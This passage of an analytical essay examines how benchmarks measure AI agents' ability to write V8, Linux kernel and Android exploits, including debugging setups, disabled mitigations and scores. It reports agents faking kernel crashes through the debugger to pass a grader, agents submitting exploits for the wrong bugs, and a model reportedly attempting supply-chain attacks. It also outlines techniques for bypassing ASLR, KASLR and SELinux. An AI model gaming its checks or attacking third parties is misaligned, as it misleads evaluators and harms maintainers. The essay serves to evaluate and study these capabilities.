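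Results also depended on the type of bug. The public models made most of their progress on type confusions in WebAssembly (a binary format for code compiled from languages such as C), where the relevant code is compact and the route from error to primitive is short. According to Lee and Brumley, none of the public models built a primitive from a bug in a JIT compiler. They point out that these bugs rarely cause crashes, because the compiler can emit wrong code without causing a visible memory error. AddressSanitizer and comparisons between crashing and non-crashing runs therefore tend to miss them. Forced compilation and V8's internal checks should help most with these bugs, but the public models had both available and still built no primitives from them. Mythos Preview reached code execution on three JIT compiler bugs.

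### Scores since May

The public leaderboard reports average progress up the ladder across all the bugs, as well as the number of complete exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, plots the average fraction of the 16 flags that a model earns. In May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags, or 62%, in runs with reminders. The benchmark's software sends these reminders automatically, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* calls them human hints. Across runs with and without reminders, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 bugs.

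By September, OpenAI had reported benchmark scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, taking each model's best result at any effort setting. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5. In the Inspect version, a run that reaches code execution receives all 16 points. If OpenAI scored its runs similarly, Astra achieved code execution on all 41 bugs. The May finding that public models cannot reliably escape the V8 sandbox was out of date within four months.

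A perfect score on old bugs could partly reflect what a model remembers, since the patches are public and so are write-ups of some of the exploits. In the main runs, Lee and Brumley's grader gave no credit to any of 429 scripts that contained a copied address, but it can't stop a model from recalling a technique. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites contamination as the reason for building a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August. The agent had to achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, although Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities.

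Memory may account for some of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the newer test also targets a full browser, which is harder to exploit than d8, and OpenAI notes that some of the newer bugs may not allow code execution at all. OpenAI calls the test an internal port of ExploitBench, so the agents probably had similar tools. Astra already scored 100% on the original 41 bugs, but more tools might raise its score on the newer ones, although nobody has published a comparison.

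Brumley himself warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that the V8 results may not carry over to other targets, such as a web application. The same caution applies to tools, because V8's developers provide an object printer, a debug shell and custom gdb commands, and few other targets come with as much tooling.

### A crash that only the debug build showed

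In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, the agent gets an input that triggers the bug but, by default, not the patch. For bugs that Google's fuzzers found, the original inputs are private, so Wang and colleagues took the inputs from the tests that V8's developers added with each fix. The developers write these tests to catch the bug in their own set-up, which usually has natives syntax enabled and often uses a debug build.

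One of these inputs gave GPT-5.4 the debug-only crash mentioned in the previous section. It is a five-line script for a bug in Maglev, one of V8's JIT compilers. The script uses percent-sign functions to have Maglev compile a small function that calls the string method `slice` on its argument, then calls that function with no argument. In a debug build, V8 stops during compilation because an internal check finds that Maglev is about to generate code that reads a string's length from a value that may not be a string. The release build lacks this check, and the script ends in a harmless TypeError because it calls a method on a missing value.

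The failed check identifies the condition that Maglev violated and the line of source code where it happened, as soon as the mistake occurs. A release build would show the damage later, somewhere else, or, in this case, not at all. Someone who tried the script only on the release build could reasonably have closed the report as harmless.

But the debug build also misrepresents the release build, which is the one users run. The supplied script fails a check in the debug build but doesn't crash the release build, so counting the failed check as a crash would overstate what the script does. The check also stops the process before the faulty code can run. A developer who worked only in the debug build would therefore never see what that code does to memory, and she couldn't finish an exploit there because the exploit depends on the mistake that triggers the check. An `optdebug` build has the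 same problem, since it keeps the checks.

After seeing only the TypeError on the release build, GPT-5.4 worked out that the missing argument mattered only because it produced a value that wasn't a string. The release build happened to handle the fuzzer's value safely, so the model tried a different kind of value and got the build to read memory beyond the end of an object. Two development aids helped it confirm this: a printout of Maglev's internal representation of the compiled function, which showed the unsafe read, and gdb breakpoints, which it used to check the bytes its script had read.

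The model then built a complete exploit and captured the flag from the graded target. The run took 71 minutes and 447 shell commands, and cost $15.80. Google's fuzzers had reported the bug in October 2025, after the end of GPT-5.4's training data, so the model is unlikely to have remembered a solution. But when Wang and colleagues turned the standard protections back on, GPT-5.4 no longer achieved code execution.

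Besides the script, GPT-5.4 had a task description that quoted the failed check with its file and line number and noted that the release version of Maglev generates the unsafe read anyway. The model therefore had the debug build's most useful finding before it ran anything, and a strong hint that there was more to the bug than the TypeError. An agent without that note might well have given up, as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did on ExploitGym.

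ExploitBench addresses the same problem by stating in its prompt that a failed runtime check does not count as a crash, and by letting the agent run one script on the debug and release builds within seconds and compare the results. In ExploitGym, the agent would have to compile the debug build itself, which could take much of its two hours because V8 is so large. Lacking a debug build hardly matters when the bug report already contains what that build would have shown. With a vaguer report, an agent that skips the debug build to save time could miss the cause of the bug.

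## Debugging the Linux kernel in a virtual machine

The kernel controls the hardware, starts and stops programs, and decides which memory each program may use. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug can usually turn an ordinary account into root, the administrator account that controls the whole machine. On its own, gdb is much less help with the kernel than with d8, because it relies on the kernel to pause other programs and read their memory. If a developer paused the kernel of her own machine, gdb would stop too.

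### Crashes, shared memory and timing

The toy program that printed a freed contact's name could crash without disturbing anything else on the machine. A serious kernel error can crash the whole machine, including the debugger, and lose any output the developer had not saved. After a milder error, the kernel kills the process that triggered it and keeps running, but the kernel's own memory may be damaged, so the developer can't rely on what she sees afterwards.

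The kernel also allocates from one shared heap whenever any process opens a file or sends a packet. The toy program had its heap to itself, so the note reliably took the freed contact's place. If the contact were a kernel object, an allocation for an unrelated process could fill the gap first, and the same test might crash the machine on one run and do nothing on the next. In *kGym & kAgent* (2025), DAPLab, a Columbia University group that builds AI agents to repair kernel bugs, calls kernel crashes subtle, nondeterministic and cryptic.

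Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which appear only if two processors act in a particular order, sometimes within a few microseconds of each other. A breakpoint changes the timing, so the bug may not appear during debugging.

### The kernel as a guest

Developers avoid the first problem by running the kernel inside QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer. The developer's machine is the host, and the kernel she is studying runs as a guest. If the guest crashes, she only has to restart QEMU. KVM, a Linux feature that uses the processor's support for virtual machines, runs most of the guest's instructions directly on the host's processor, so the guest is nearly as fast as a real machine.

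QEMU holds the guest's memory and registers, so it can freeze the guest and show its state without relying on software in the guest. Gdb runs on the host and connects to a small server in QEMU called a gdb stub. The Linux kernel documentation's *Debugging kernel and modules via gdb* also lists kgdb, a debugger inside the kernel, and JTAG, a hardware connection to the processor, but its tutorial uses QEMU. The developer can set a breakpoint almost anywhere in the kernel. When a processor reaches it, the whole guest stops, and she can inspect any object in kernel memory, no matter which process caused the kernel to create it.

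An exploit developer needs symbols to debug the kernel, so she compiles it with debugging information and opens `vmlinux`, the uncompressed kernel file that contains this information, in gdb. The kernel's source tree includes helper scripts for gdb, one of which reads the kernel's log from memory and works even after the guest has hung. She can't make a full debug build, because Linux doesn't compile without optimisation. Even with every extra check switched on, the compiler merges some functions, and gdb reports some variables as "optimized out".

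The addresses in `vmlinux` are correct only if the kernel loads at its default location. With KASLR on, the kernel loads somewhere else, so gdb looks for every function at the wrong address. The Linux kernel documentation therefore recommends turning KASLR off, either with the boot option `nokaslr` or by leaving it out of the build.

People learning this work get the same setup. pwn.college, a training site from Arizona State University, has a practice mode for its kernel exercises, in which students edit the script that starts the virtual machine. The notes suggest turning KASLR off, turning KVM on for speed, and opening the port for gdb.

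### KASAN and snapshots

The kernel has its own version of AddressSanitizer, called the Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN). If the contact program were part of the kernel, an abridged KASAN report on its bug might look like this (the names and numbers are invented):

```
BUG: KASAN: slab-use-after-free in contact_print+0x2f/0x60
Read of size 8 at addr ffff888104a3c1e0 by task reader/412

Allocated by task 398:
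 contact_create+0x41/0xa0
Freed by task 405:
 contact_delete+0x33/0x50

The buggy address belongs to the object at ffff888104a3c1e0
 which belongs to the cache kmalloc-16 of size 16
```

Process 398 created the contact, process 405 freed it and process 412 tried to read it. A developer watching only process 412 would have missed the cause. The last line shows which group of 16-byte blocks the contact came from, so she can tell what kinds of object could take its place.

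Without KASAN, the same read might crash the kernel seconds later in unrelated code, or not crash it at all. By default, the kernel keeps running after a KASAN report, whereas AddressSanitizer normally stops the program.

Like AddressSanitizer, KASAN delays the reuse of freed memory, so developers usually switch to a kernel without it to build the exploit. KASAN also slows the kernel, which changes the outcome of race conditions.

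Snapshots remove some of the randomness between attempts. QEMU can save a running guest's entire state, including its memory, and restore it later. After each crash, the developer can return to the same running processes and the same objects on the heap, which makes attempts much easier to compare. But an exploit that succeeds every time from one snapshot has only been shown to work with one arrangement of memory, so the developer still has to test it on freshly booted machines.

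### K-REPRO, a harness built this way

In *Patch-to-PoC* (February 2026), Pu, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, gave AI agents almost exactly this set-up. Their system, K-REPRO, takes the identifier of a security patch in the Linux source history as its only input, and the agent has to write a program that triggers the bug the patch fixed.

An ordinary script, with no language model involved, first fetches the source as it was one commit before the patch and builds a kernel from it with KASAN on. The agent then has four groups of tools:

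- **Code browsing.** The agent can look up where the source defines or uses a name, and fetch chosen lines from a file. The kernel's source is far too large for a model to read whole.
- **Control of the virtual machine.** The agent can start and restart the guest, always from the same snapshot. One command compiles a C program and copies it into the guest.
- **Console access.** The agent can run commands in the guest and interrupt them. Kernel messages arrive in the same stream as the output of its commands, so a KASAN report appears without a separate request.
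- **gdb.** The agent can set breakpoints, read registers and memory, and send gdb any other command.

K-REPRO also detects when the guest has stopped at a breakpoint and blocks the console tools until the guest resumes. During the stop, the console is silent, just as it would be if the kernel had hung. A person who had just set the breakpoint would know why, but an agent might well conclude that its test had frozen the machine and restart it.

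The prompt told the agent to read the code before running anything, to form hypotheses and drop them if the evidence contradicted them, and to keep trying. It also recommended short time limits for commands and discouraged searching all of kernel memory. Each run could last up to ten hours, with no limit on cost.

Pu and colleagues took their bugs from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating Linux kernel exploits, so every bug is known to be exploitable. They started with 116 and kept the 100 whose fix was in the main Linux source and whose kernel would boot in their virtual machine. They tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its extra-high reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

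| Bugs | Reproduced, extra-high setting | Reproduced, medium setting |
|---|---|---|
| All (100) | 56 | 47 |
| Race conditions (24) | 7 | 5 |
| Other than races (76) | 49 | 42 |
| Access outside an object's bounds (16) | 14 | 14 |
| Use after free or double free (82) | 42 | 33 |
| Fixed after the models' training data ended (42) | 22 | 19 |

The two rows on memory errors leave out two bugs of rarer kinds. Races lowered the success rate most clearly, and bugs that depend on when an object is freed were harder than simple overruns even after Pu and colleagues allowed for races. Recalling published exploits seems to have helped little, if at all, since the stronger setting still reproduced just over half of the bugs too new to be in its training data.

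With that setting, a run took 19 minutes on average and cost about $4, and every successful run finished within 34 minutes, well under the ten-hour limit. Individual results were less stable than the total. A second round under identical conditions reproduced 52 bugs, but 18 of the 100 had a different outcome from the first round. After the researchers had repeated the failures until nothing new succeeded, 64 bugs had been reproduced in at least one round.

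The agents also compare well with fuzzing, the older automatic way to crash a kernel. SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers its inputs towards the code a patch changed, reproduced 42 of 100 bugs in an earlier experiment, taking nearly 12 hours each. On 85 of the same bugs, K-REPRO reproduced 57, in 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. Pu and colleagues left out the other 15 because they could not rebuild the old kernels. The bugs came from public fuzzing reports, so the model may have seen some of the crashing programs before.

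### What the agents did with gdb

In the stronger setting, the model made about 130 tool calls per bug, including about 55 to the guest's console, 40 to the source code and 24 to the debugger. It set breakpoints for 62 of the 100 bugs, and the kernel reached at least one breakpoint in 59 of those cases. It inspected values in gdb an average of 5.4 times per bug. Stepping, which means running the code one line or instruction at a time, was rare, with three such commands in all the runs.

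A person often steps through unfamiliar code to see which path it takes. The agents had usually read the code already, and they used gdb to check predictions about whether the kernel reached a certain function and what a certain field held when it did. In the ten successful runs that Pu and colleagues examined closely, gdb's output mostly confirmed the agent's prediction and rarely led it to correct its program. This fits with their finding that success rates barely changed when they removed gdb.

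In the failed runs too, the agents could generally get to the relevant code but couldn't make the error happen there. In all 29 failures where the agent in the stronger setting had set a breakpoint, the kernel reached one. Pu and colleagues examined 13 bugs that no configuration had reproduced and that had a human write-up. In eight, the agent had misunderstood the cause. For one bug, the patch mentioned a type of object, and the agents tried to make the kernel use a freed object of that type. The published exploit corrupts a related type that the patch doesn't mention. gdb would have shown the agents either object, but they had reason to look only at the one the patch mentioned.

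Two more of the 13 were races with too short a window. The last three failed because of the environment, such as a kernel build that lacked an option the bug needed. Those agents used a debugger, symbols and KASAN on a machine where the bug may have been impossible to trigger.

### Four artificial crashes

A script scored K-REPRO's runs. It checked that the agent had submitted a program and a report, and searched the virtual machine's log for a kernel crash. The agent was supposed to work only through ordinary programs inside the virtual machine, so a crash should have meant that the agent had triggered a kernel bug.

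But gdb can write to memory as well as read it. In four cases the agents crashed the kernel by using the debugger to alter kernel memory or call kernel functions directly. Someone with that access can crash any kernel, even one without a bug. Pu and colleagues classed these runs as cheating, counted them as failures, and added rules to their script to catch others. They found the problem when they manually reviewed the logs and tool calls from the stronger model's successful runs.

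Some of this may have started innocently. Developers normally change values in the debugger to see what happens, and one might do so to learn whether a suspected error would have serious effects, but she would not report the resulting crash as a reproduction. The harness made the confusion possible because it used the same virtual machine for development and grading. If the script had rerun each finished program on a fresh guest with no debugger attached, a crash made in gdb would not have recurred.

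### How far a crash is from an exploit

K-REPRO's 56% is the share of bugs the agent triggered. In the stages that Lee and Brumley use for V8, triggering a bug comes just after reaching the faulty code and before gaining the first primitive. A single KASAN report of a bad read counts as a success, although the same read might go unnoticed in a release build. The kernelCTF entries prove that all 100 bugs are exploitable, but the agents' task in K-REPRO did not include exploiting any of them.

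In a case from July 2026, Lee Jia Jie of the security firm STAR Labs used AI to help find a race in the kernel's network code and to write a program that triggers it under KASAN. The finished exploit is separate from that program and contains fixed offsets for one build of CentOS Stream 9, so anyone targeting another kernel would have to rebuild it (The Hacker News, *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit*, 2026). A program that only triggers the error usually needs no such details, so it can often run unchanged on many kernel versions.

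In October 2026, OpenAI used a model it had not yet released to find and exploit bugs in the latest Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents listed 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (75%) in 30 hours. Exploit-writing agents then took the most promising bugs and produced 1,169 working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws, on machines with a regular distribution's standard protections switched on. The run cost $1.2 million.

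These agents also had to find their bugs, so none of their results corresponds exactly to K-REPRO's figure. The gap between triggering a bug and exploiting it has clearly narrowed for the strongest models but has not closed, and the exploit stage needs its own checks. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits used an unknown bug other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check of which bug each exploit uses.

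### ExploitGym's kernel tasks

ExploitGym starts roughly where K-REPRO stops. For each of its 193 kernel bugs, the agent receives a small program that triggers the error and has to turn it into an exploit. The bugs come from kernelCTF and from syzbot, Google's service for continuously fuzzing the kernel. For the kernelCTF bugs, Wang and colleagues cut the published exploits down to the trigger.

Each connection to the graded target gets a fresh virtual machine. The agent's program runs there in a low-privilege sandbox, and only a process with real root privileges can read the disk that holds the flag. KASLR was off on this machine too in the main runs, so the agent could use addresses from the kernel image it had been given.

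GPT-5.5 solved 22 of these tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, although Mythos Preview did better on userspace programs and V8. No other model solved more than one. Wang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It may not mean much, because each model had one attempt per task, and K-REPRO's repeat runs show how many outcomes can change between identical attempts on kernel bugs.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why the kernel is harder to exploit than their other targets. Other processes disturb the shared heap, many bugs are races whose timing the attacker can't fully control, and a small change of version or configuration can require a different exploit. The fourth reason is that debugging is "severely constrained", since inspecting a kernel requires a special set-up and a crash leaves little information.

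They did not measure how much each reason contributes. The first three would also apply to a human expert with every tool she wanted, although her tools would help with some of them. For instance, she could stop the guest to see what was on the heap, and return to a snapshot after each failed race. The fourth is partly a property of the harness, because evaluators can choose to supply the special set-up.

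Some of the tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to tools. The kernelCTF bugs all have working exploits, but nobody has shown that every syzbot bug can lead to root. Pu and colleagues used syzbot's standard configuration because it includes KASAN, a sanitizer that delays the reuse of freed memory. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their userspace targets without sanitizers, but they don't describe doing the same for the ready-made kernel images that come with syzbot reports. If those images went into the graded target unchanged, an agent may have had to exploit a use-after-free bug despite that delay, which would be harder than exploiting the same bug on a machine that people actually use.

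### Whether an agent could boot its own kernel

Wang and colleagues supply the kernel's source, compiled image and launch script, as they do for userspace programs, so the agent has most of what it needs to set up its own copy for development. QEMU and gdb are in the Ubuntu repositories that agents are allowed to use. An agent that thinks of it should therefore be able to boot the kernel locally in QEMU and attach gdb from outside the virtual machine.

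Hardware acceleration is less certain. The graded targets run under KVM, so at least some of the benchmark's host machines support it. But a Docker container can use KVM only if whoever starts it gives it access to the host's KVM device, and Wang and colleagues mention KVM only for the graded target. Without KVM, QEMU has to translate the guest's instructions in software, and the guest runs many times slower.

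Students in pwn.college's *Kernel Exploitation*, a 2024 university course, also worked without virtualization, which the organisers had to disable for technical reasons. The organisers warned them that the virtual machine would be slow and advised them to compile their programs outside it. But the students had a command that started the kernel debugger for them, and they had far longer than two hours. Software emulation also changes how long operations take relative to one another, so an agent could tune an exploit for a race condition on its local copy and find that the timing was wrong on the graded target.

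Getting debugging symbols could also take time. The compiled images that boot a machine normally lack full debugging information. Linux keeps a table of its function names inside the image for crash messages, and an agent can recover those. But to have gdb print an object's fields by name, the agent would probably have to rebuild the kernel from source. As with V8, this could use up much of the two hours, and a slightly different compiler might produce a kernel whose addresses don't match the target's.

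K-REPRO's agents didn't have to do any of this, because a script had built the kernel, prepared the snapshot and connected gdb before they started. An evaluator could make this environment the development copy for ExploitGym's kernel tasks and leave the remote target unchanged. The agents could then spend their two hours on the exploit, and nothing they did in the debugger could produce a flag.

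## Switching security mitigations off during development

Kernel developers turn KASLR off so that gdb looks for functions at the right addresses. Exploit developers also switch mitigations off to make failures easier to diagnose. Most failed exploits end in a crash, which rarely shows which part of the plan was wrong. Turning protections off reduces the number of possible causes.

### One obstacle at a time

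Suppose an overflow in an ordinary program lets a developer overwrite a function pointer, an address the program will later jump to. She tries to make the program jump to a C library function instead, but her first attempt crashes. She may have misjudged the distance to the pointer, damaged something else on the way to it, or used an address that is wrong because the library has moved.

The developer turns ASLR off so that the library loads at the same address on every run. She can then read the function's address in gdb and write it into her exploit as a constant. If the program still crashes, she can rule out a changed library address as the cause. Once the jump works, she turns ASLR back on, and the exploit fails again because the constant no longer matches the function's address. Her remaining problem is to learn that address while the program is running.

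ASLR moves a library as a single block, so one leaked address is enough to work out the others. Suppose the leaked address belongs to a function 0x80000 bytes into the library, and the function the developer wants is 0x50000 bytes in. If the leak is 0x7f31c0080000, the library starts at 0x7f31c0000000 on this run and her function is at 0x7f31c0050000. The exploit can do this arithmetic itself, and the rest of its code can often stay the same. Getting the leak may still be harder than everything she did before, because it can take a second bug or a different use of the first one.

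Turning off the V8 heap sandbox removes a larger part of the job, because the developer no longer has to escape it. Lee and Brumley's results give a rough idea of how much work the escape adds. On the bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it could read and write inside the sandbox by about turn 60 (a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call) and reached code execution between turns 110 and 200. Escaping the sandbox and taking control therefore took about as long as all the earlier work, and sometimes twice as long.

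Some work done without a mitigation is useless once the mitigation is turned back on. GPT-5.4's exploit for the Maglev bug depended on forged string objects that pointed to memory outside V8's heap. With the standard protections restored, the model couldn't reliably work out addresses because of ASLR, and the sandbox blocked the forged objects. A developer who intends to turn the sandbox back on can study the bug in an unprotected build, but she would be unwise to design the second half of her exploit there.

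pwn.college's advice to turn KASLR off covers the first half of this routine, and Backhouse's return to the original program resembles the second. The clearest example of the whole sequence happened by accident, during OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model took 29 hours to find new bugs in a browser and get code running outside the browser's sandbox. Investigators then discovered that the build lacked some production mitigations. Astra adapted its exploit to the official stable release in another 12 hours, so restoring the missing protections took a little under a third of the total time. This is a single case, and a run that started on the official release might have gone a different way.

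### Which copy has the protections

Evaluators have to decide whether to enable mitigations on the agent's development copy and, separately, on the graded target. If both lack mitigations, an agent can score with an exploit that would fail on software in use. If both have them and the agent can't change its own copy, it has to deal with every mitigation at once, which a human developer would avoid. The only design that matches human practice is a staged one, where the agent may turn mitigations off in its development copy but its exploit has to work on a graded target that has them on.

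The table places ExploitGym, ExploitBench and a newer evaluation on Android, which Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, built around a staged design.

| Evaluation | Development copy | Graded target |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, main runs | Mitigations already off | Mitigations off |
| ExploitGym, repeat runs | Agent can switch most of them off | Mitigations on |
| ExploitBench | Agent can rebuild V8 without them | Mitigations on |
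| *Aftershock* | Agent has root access | Mitigations on |

None of these harnesses forbids the agent from switching off mitigations in its own copy of the target. But an agent that doesn't think of doing so, or doesn't have time, develops its exploit with the mitigations on, just as it would if switching them off were forbidden.

In ExploitGym's repeat runs, the target affected how easily the agent could switch a mitigation off. For a userspace program, the agent could recompile the supplied source without stack canaries. ASLR is harder to remove because it is a kernel setting, and a container shares its host's kernel. An agent normally can't change that setting from inside the container, and Docker's usual restrictions can also stop gdb from turning randomisation off for a single program. The agent can still look up the current addresses in gdb on each run, which gives it much of the benefit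 of turning ASLR off.

To switch off V8's sandbox, the agent would have to compile another copy of V8 without it. ExploitGym's network rules let agents download the build tools, so this was possible, though slow. Switching off KASLR takes only one extra boot option, provided the agent has managed to start its own virtual machine.

ExploitBench's prompt gives the agent more encouragement. It includes the command for rebuilding V8 and says that the agent may modify the engine locally, though it doesn't suggest removing the sandbox. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts for all the public models, so anyone could count how many agents built a weaker copy of V8 before attacking the protected one.

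### ExploitGym's successes with mitigations restored

After the main runs, ExploitGym repeated every task that a model had solved with standard mitigations turned on. Userspace programs got ASLR, stack canaries and position-independent code, which lets ASLR move the program itself as well as its libraries. V8 got ASLR and the heap sandbox. For the kernel, the harness can turn on KASLR and stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces. These are private environments in which a user has some of an administrator's powers and can reach more of the kernel's code.

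The table shows the number of successes before and after, with the share that survived.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace | 107 → 25 (23%) | 71 → 10 (14%) | 38 → 2 (5%) |
| V8 | 38 → 17 (45%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 15 → 0 (0%) |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 (25%) | 22 → 8 (36%) | 1 → 1 (100%) |
| All | 157 → 45 (29%) | 120 → 21 (18%) | 54 → 3 (6%) |

The other four models had 38 successes between them without mitigations and none with them.

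The researchers repeated only tasks that a model had already solved, so these percentages are not success rates on protected software in general. Mythos Preview's 45 successes, for example, come from 157 selected tasks out of 898. The models would presumably have failed most of the other tasks again, since a mitigation seldom makes a bug easier to exploit. But some failures in the main runs were due to bad luck or lack of time, and a second attempt might have succeeded even with the mitigations on.

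Repeating only the successes also has the opposite problem, because some would have failed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. In Pu and colleagues' two identical rounds of kernel tests, 11 of the 56 first-round successes failed in the second round, while seven first-round failures succeeded.

If ExploitGym's results varied as much, about 126 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have succeeded again in a repeat run with the mitigations still off. The drop from 126 to 45 would still be large, but the mitigations would account for less of the total drop than the table suggests. The comparison is rough because triggering a kernel bug is a different task from exploiting a userspace program. Running the same tasks again without mitigations would have measured the variation directly.

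A human developer restoring a mitigation would keep her working exploit and add what it now lacks, as Astra did with the browser. In the repeat runs, ExploitGym's agents apparently started each task again from the supplied input. They may therefore have spent much of the second run redoing work a person would already have finished, and some of the lost exploits may have needed only a small addition.

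Agents sometimes got past ASLR without leaking an address. Linux moves memory in whole pages of 4,096 bytes, so the last 12 bits of an address stay the same on every run. Some agents changed only the end of an existing pointer and guessed the few bits they couldn't know. Against KASLR, some used side channels, such as timing differences that reveal where the kernel is.

Agents used previously published techniques to escape the V8 sandbox. The tasks use old versions of V8, and these techniques may no longer work on the current one. Even a success with every mitigation on can therefore overstate what the model could do to an up-to-date browser.

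The kernel figures are too small to support much comparison between models. Some of the tasks may also have become impossible, because an ordinary user can reach certain kernel bugs only from inside a user namespace. If the harness blocked namespaces for such a bug, the agent could not reach the faulty code. This is a realistic effect of the protection, but the resulting failure doesn't measure the agent's skill at getting around KASLR.

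ExploitBench offers a rough check for V8. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 51% of the bugs for which it had built primitives inside the sandbox, close to the 45% of its ExploitGym exploits that survived. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 are zero and 11%. The benchmarks differ in tasks, time limits and scoring, but both suggest that restoring V8's protections blocks about half of Mythos Preview's potential exploits and nearly all of GPT-5.5's.

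### The argument over disabled mitigations

Lee and Brumley object to evaluations that turn off mitigations real users have, such as the V8 sandbox, because this changes the capability being measured. Their own results support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on 16 bugs, more than any other public model without reminders, but escaped it on none. Without the sandbox, corrupting V8's heap is almost the same achievement as reaching the rest of the process, so the test would not have shown where Gemini was stuck.

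ExploitGym's harness can switch protections such as the V8 sandbox and KASLR on or off, as Cheng and colleagues describe. Comparing runs with the protections on and off is an ablation of the target's defences, meant to isolate what the protections contribute. A software maker could use the results to decide which protection deserves more work, a decision that a test with every protection permanently on can't help with.

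But the published comparison turns on all the standard mitigations for a group of tasks together, so it doesn't separate the effect of ASLR from that of canaries or the V8 sandbox. To measure the effect of the sandbox alone, the researchers would need V8 runs that differ only in whether the sandbox is on. The harness already allows this, and the main extra work would be doing the runs.

Lee and Brumley treat ExploitGym's default runs as roughly equivalent to the in-sandbox stage of ExploitBench. The obstacles are similar, but the scores differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the in-sandbox stage on 16 of 41 ExploitBench bugs but solved only two of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached it on 12 and solved three. On ExploitGym, both models tended to give up early, and they had only one attempt and no patch to read. Even without the sandbox, an agent also still has to turn a primitive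 into running code. A score on one benchmark therefore can't be converted into an expected score on the other.

Lee and Brumley nonetheless call the two benchmarks complementary. They say ExploitGym's flag is suited to measuring how many bugs yield any kind of code execution, whereas they want to know how close an agent gets to attacking software as people actually run it. Someone deciding whether a model could help an attacker today needs to know the latter, which ExploitGym's headline figure of 157 doesn't measure.

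Tests without mitigations are most useful while models are weak. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even with most defences disabled. On protected targets, GPT-5.4 had three successes and Claude Opus 4.7 had none, so the two would have looked similar if evaluators had tested only those targets. Without mitigations, GPT-5.4 had 54 successes and Claude Opus 4.7 had seven. Testing without mitigations can therefore give evaluators early warning of a new ability, before the difference shows up against real defences.

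OpenAI reported a perfect ExploitBench score for Astra, so this advantage has largely disappeared for the strongest current models. Removing protections from the ExploitBench tasks could only hide any remaining difficulty.

A headline percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing which mitigations were on. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reports that an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. That score might be quite different in another configuration, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 kept only 21 of its 120 successes.

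### Removing the scaffolding

Shehada and Qian's Android tests most closely match how a person divides the work into stages. Each task began with a public patch for the Linux kernel, which Android uses. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, first had to trigger the patched bug from an ordinary Android app, and did so for 38 of 152 candidates. It then had to build an app that gains root and turns off enforcement by SELinux, the access-control system that limits what Android apps can do.

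The agent had root access on Cuttlefish, Google's virtual Android device. During development, root access has an effect similar to switching off the kernel's protections, even though they stay on. An agent can look up a kernel address that its finished exploit would have to leak. It can also use kprobes, a Linux feature that runs extra code when the kernel reaches a chosen point, to hold a race condition open long enough to study it.

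The agent had none of this help at grading. An automatic evaluator installed the finished app on a freshly started virtual machine with production mitigations on. The agent had no access to that machine and received only a verdict and a brief reason for any failure. It could then investigate on its own machine and submit again. A separate AI reviewer checked that each successful app used the assigned bug and had no privileged help.

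Seventeen exploits passed. Shehada and Qian ran each one ten times on fresh virtual machines, with a median success rate of 90%. The agent also adapted nine of the exploits to Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded. The phone trials covered only about half of the exploits, but they suggest a pass on the protected virtual machine predicts fairly well whether an exploit will work on a real device.

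An enabled mitigation was not always much of an obstacle. Shehada and Qian cite a known way around KASLR on both Cuttlefish and Pixel phones. Five of the 17 exploits also disabled or corrupted SELinux before they gained root. This opened debugging interfaces that Android normally closes to apps, and those interfaces revealed the kernel addresses needed for the next step. On the graded target, these exploits thus regained some of the visibility the agent had during development.

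The other 21 runs failed. In five, the agent concluded that the bug could not be used to gain root. The remaining 16 used up their budget of $1,250 in model costs. In most of those, the agent already had useful primitives but was still trying to remove what Shehada and Qian call development scaffolding, such as kprobes that held a race open or addresses it had read as root.

People had published working exploits for ten of the 38 bugs, and the agent succeeded on seven of those. Its three failures all came late in the work:

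- One exploit worked while a kprobe paused part of the kernel. Without the pause, the app either missed the race or crashed the machine.
- A program started from a debugging shell gained root, but packaging it as an app changed the layout of its memory, and the exploit stopped working.
- One app gained root on the development machine but damaged the kernel so badly that it could not finish fetching the flag.

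The published exploits show that all three bugs could be exploited. A harness that graded on the development machine and accepted root access there would have counted at least the last two as successes.

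## Limits on time, output and computing power

In the Android tests, 16 runs ended because the agent had spent its $1,250 budget, often after finding useful primitives. Every harness has limits like this because models and machines cost money. Some limits end the whole run, while others apply to each command and can make a debugger hard to use even when the harness supplies one.

### A debugger in 60-second pieces

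ExploitBench's agents can use gdb and pwndbg through a tool that runs a shell command and returns its output. Lee and Brumley stop each command after 60 seconds, cut its output to 2,000 characters, and state both limits in the prompt.

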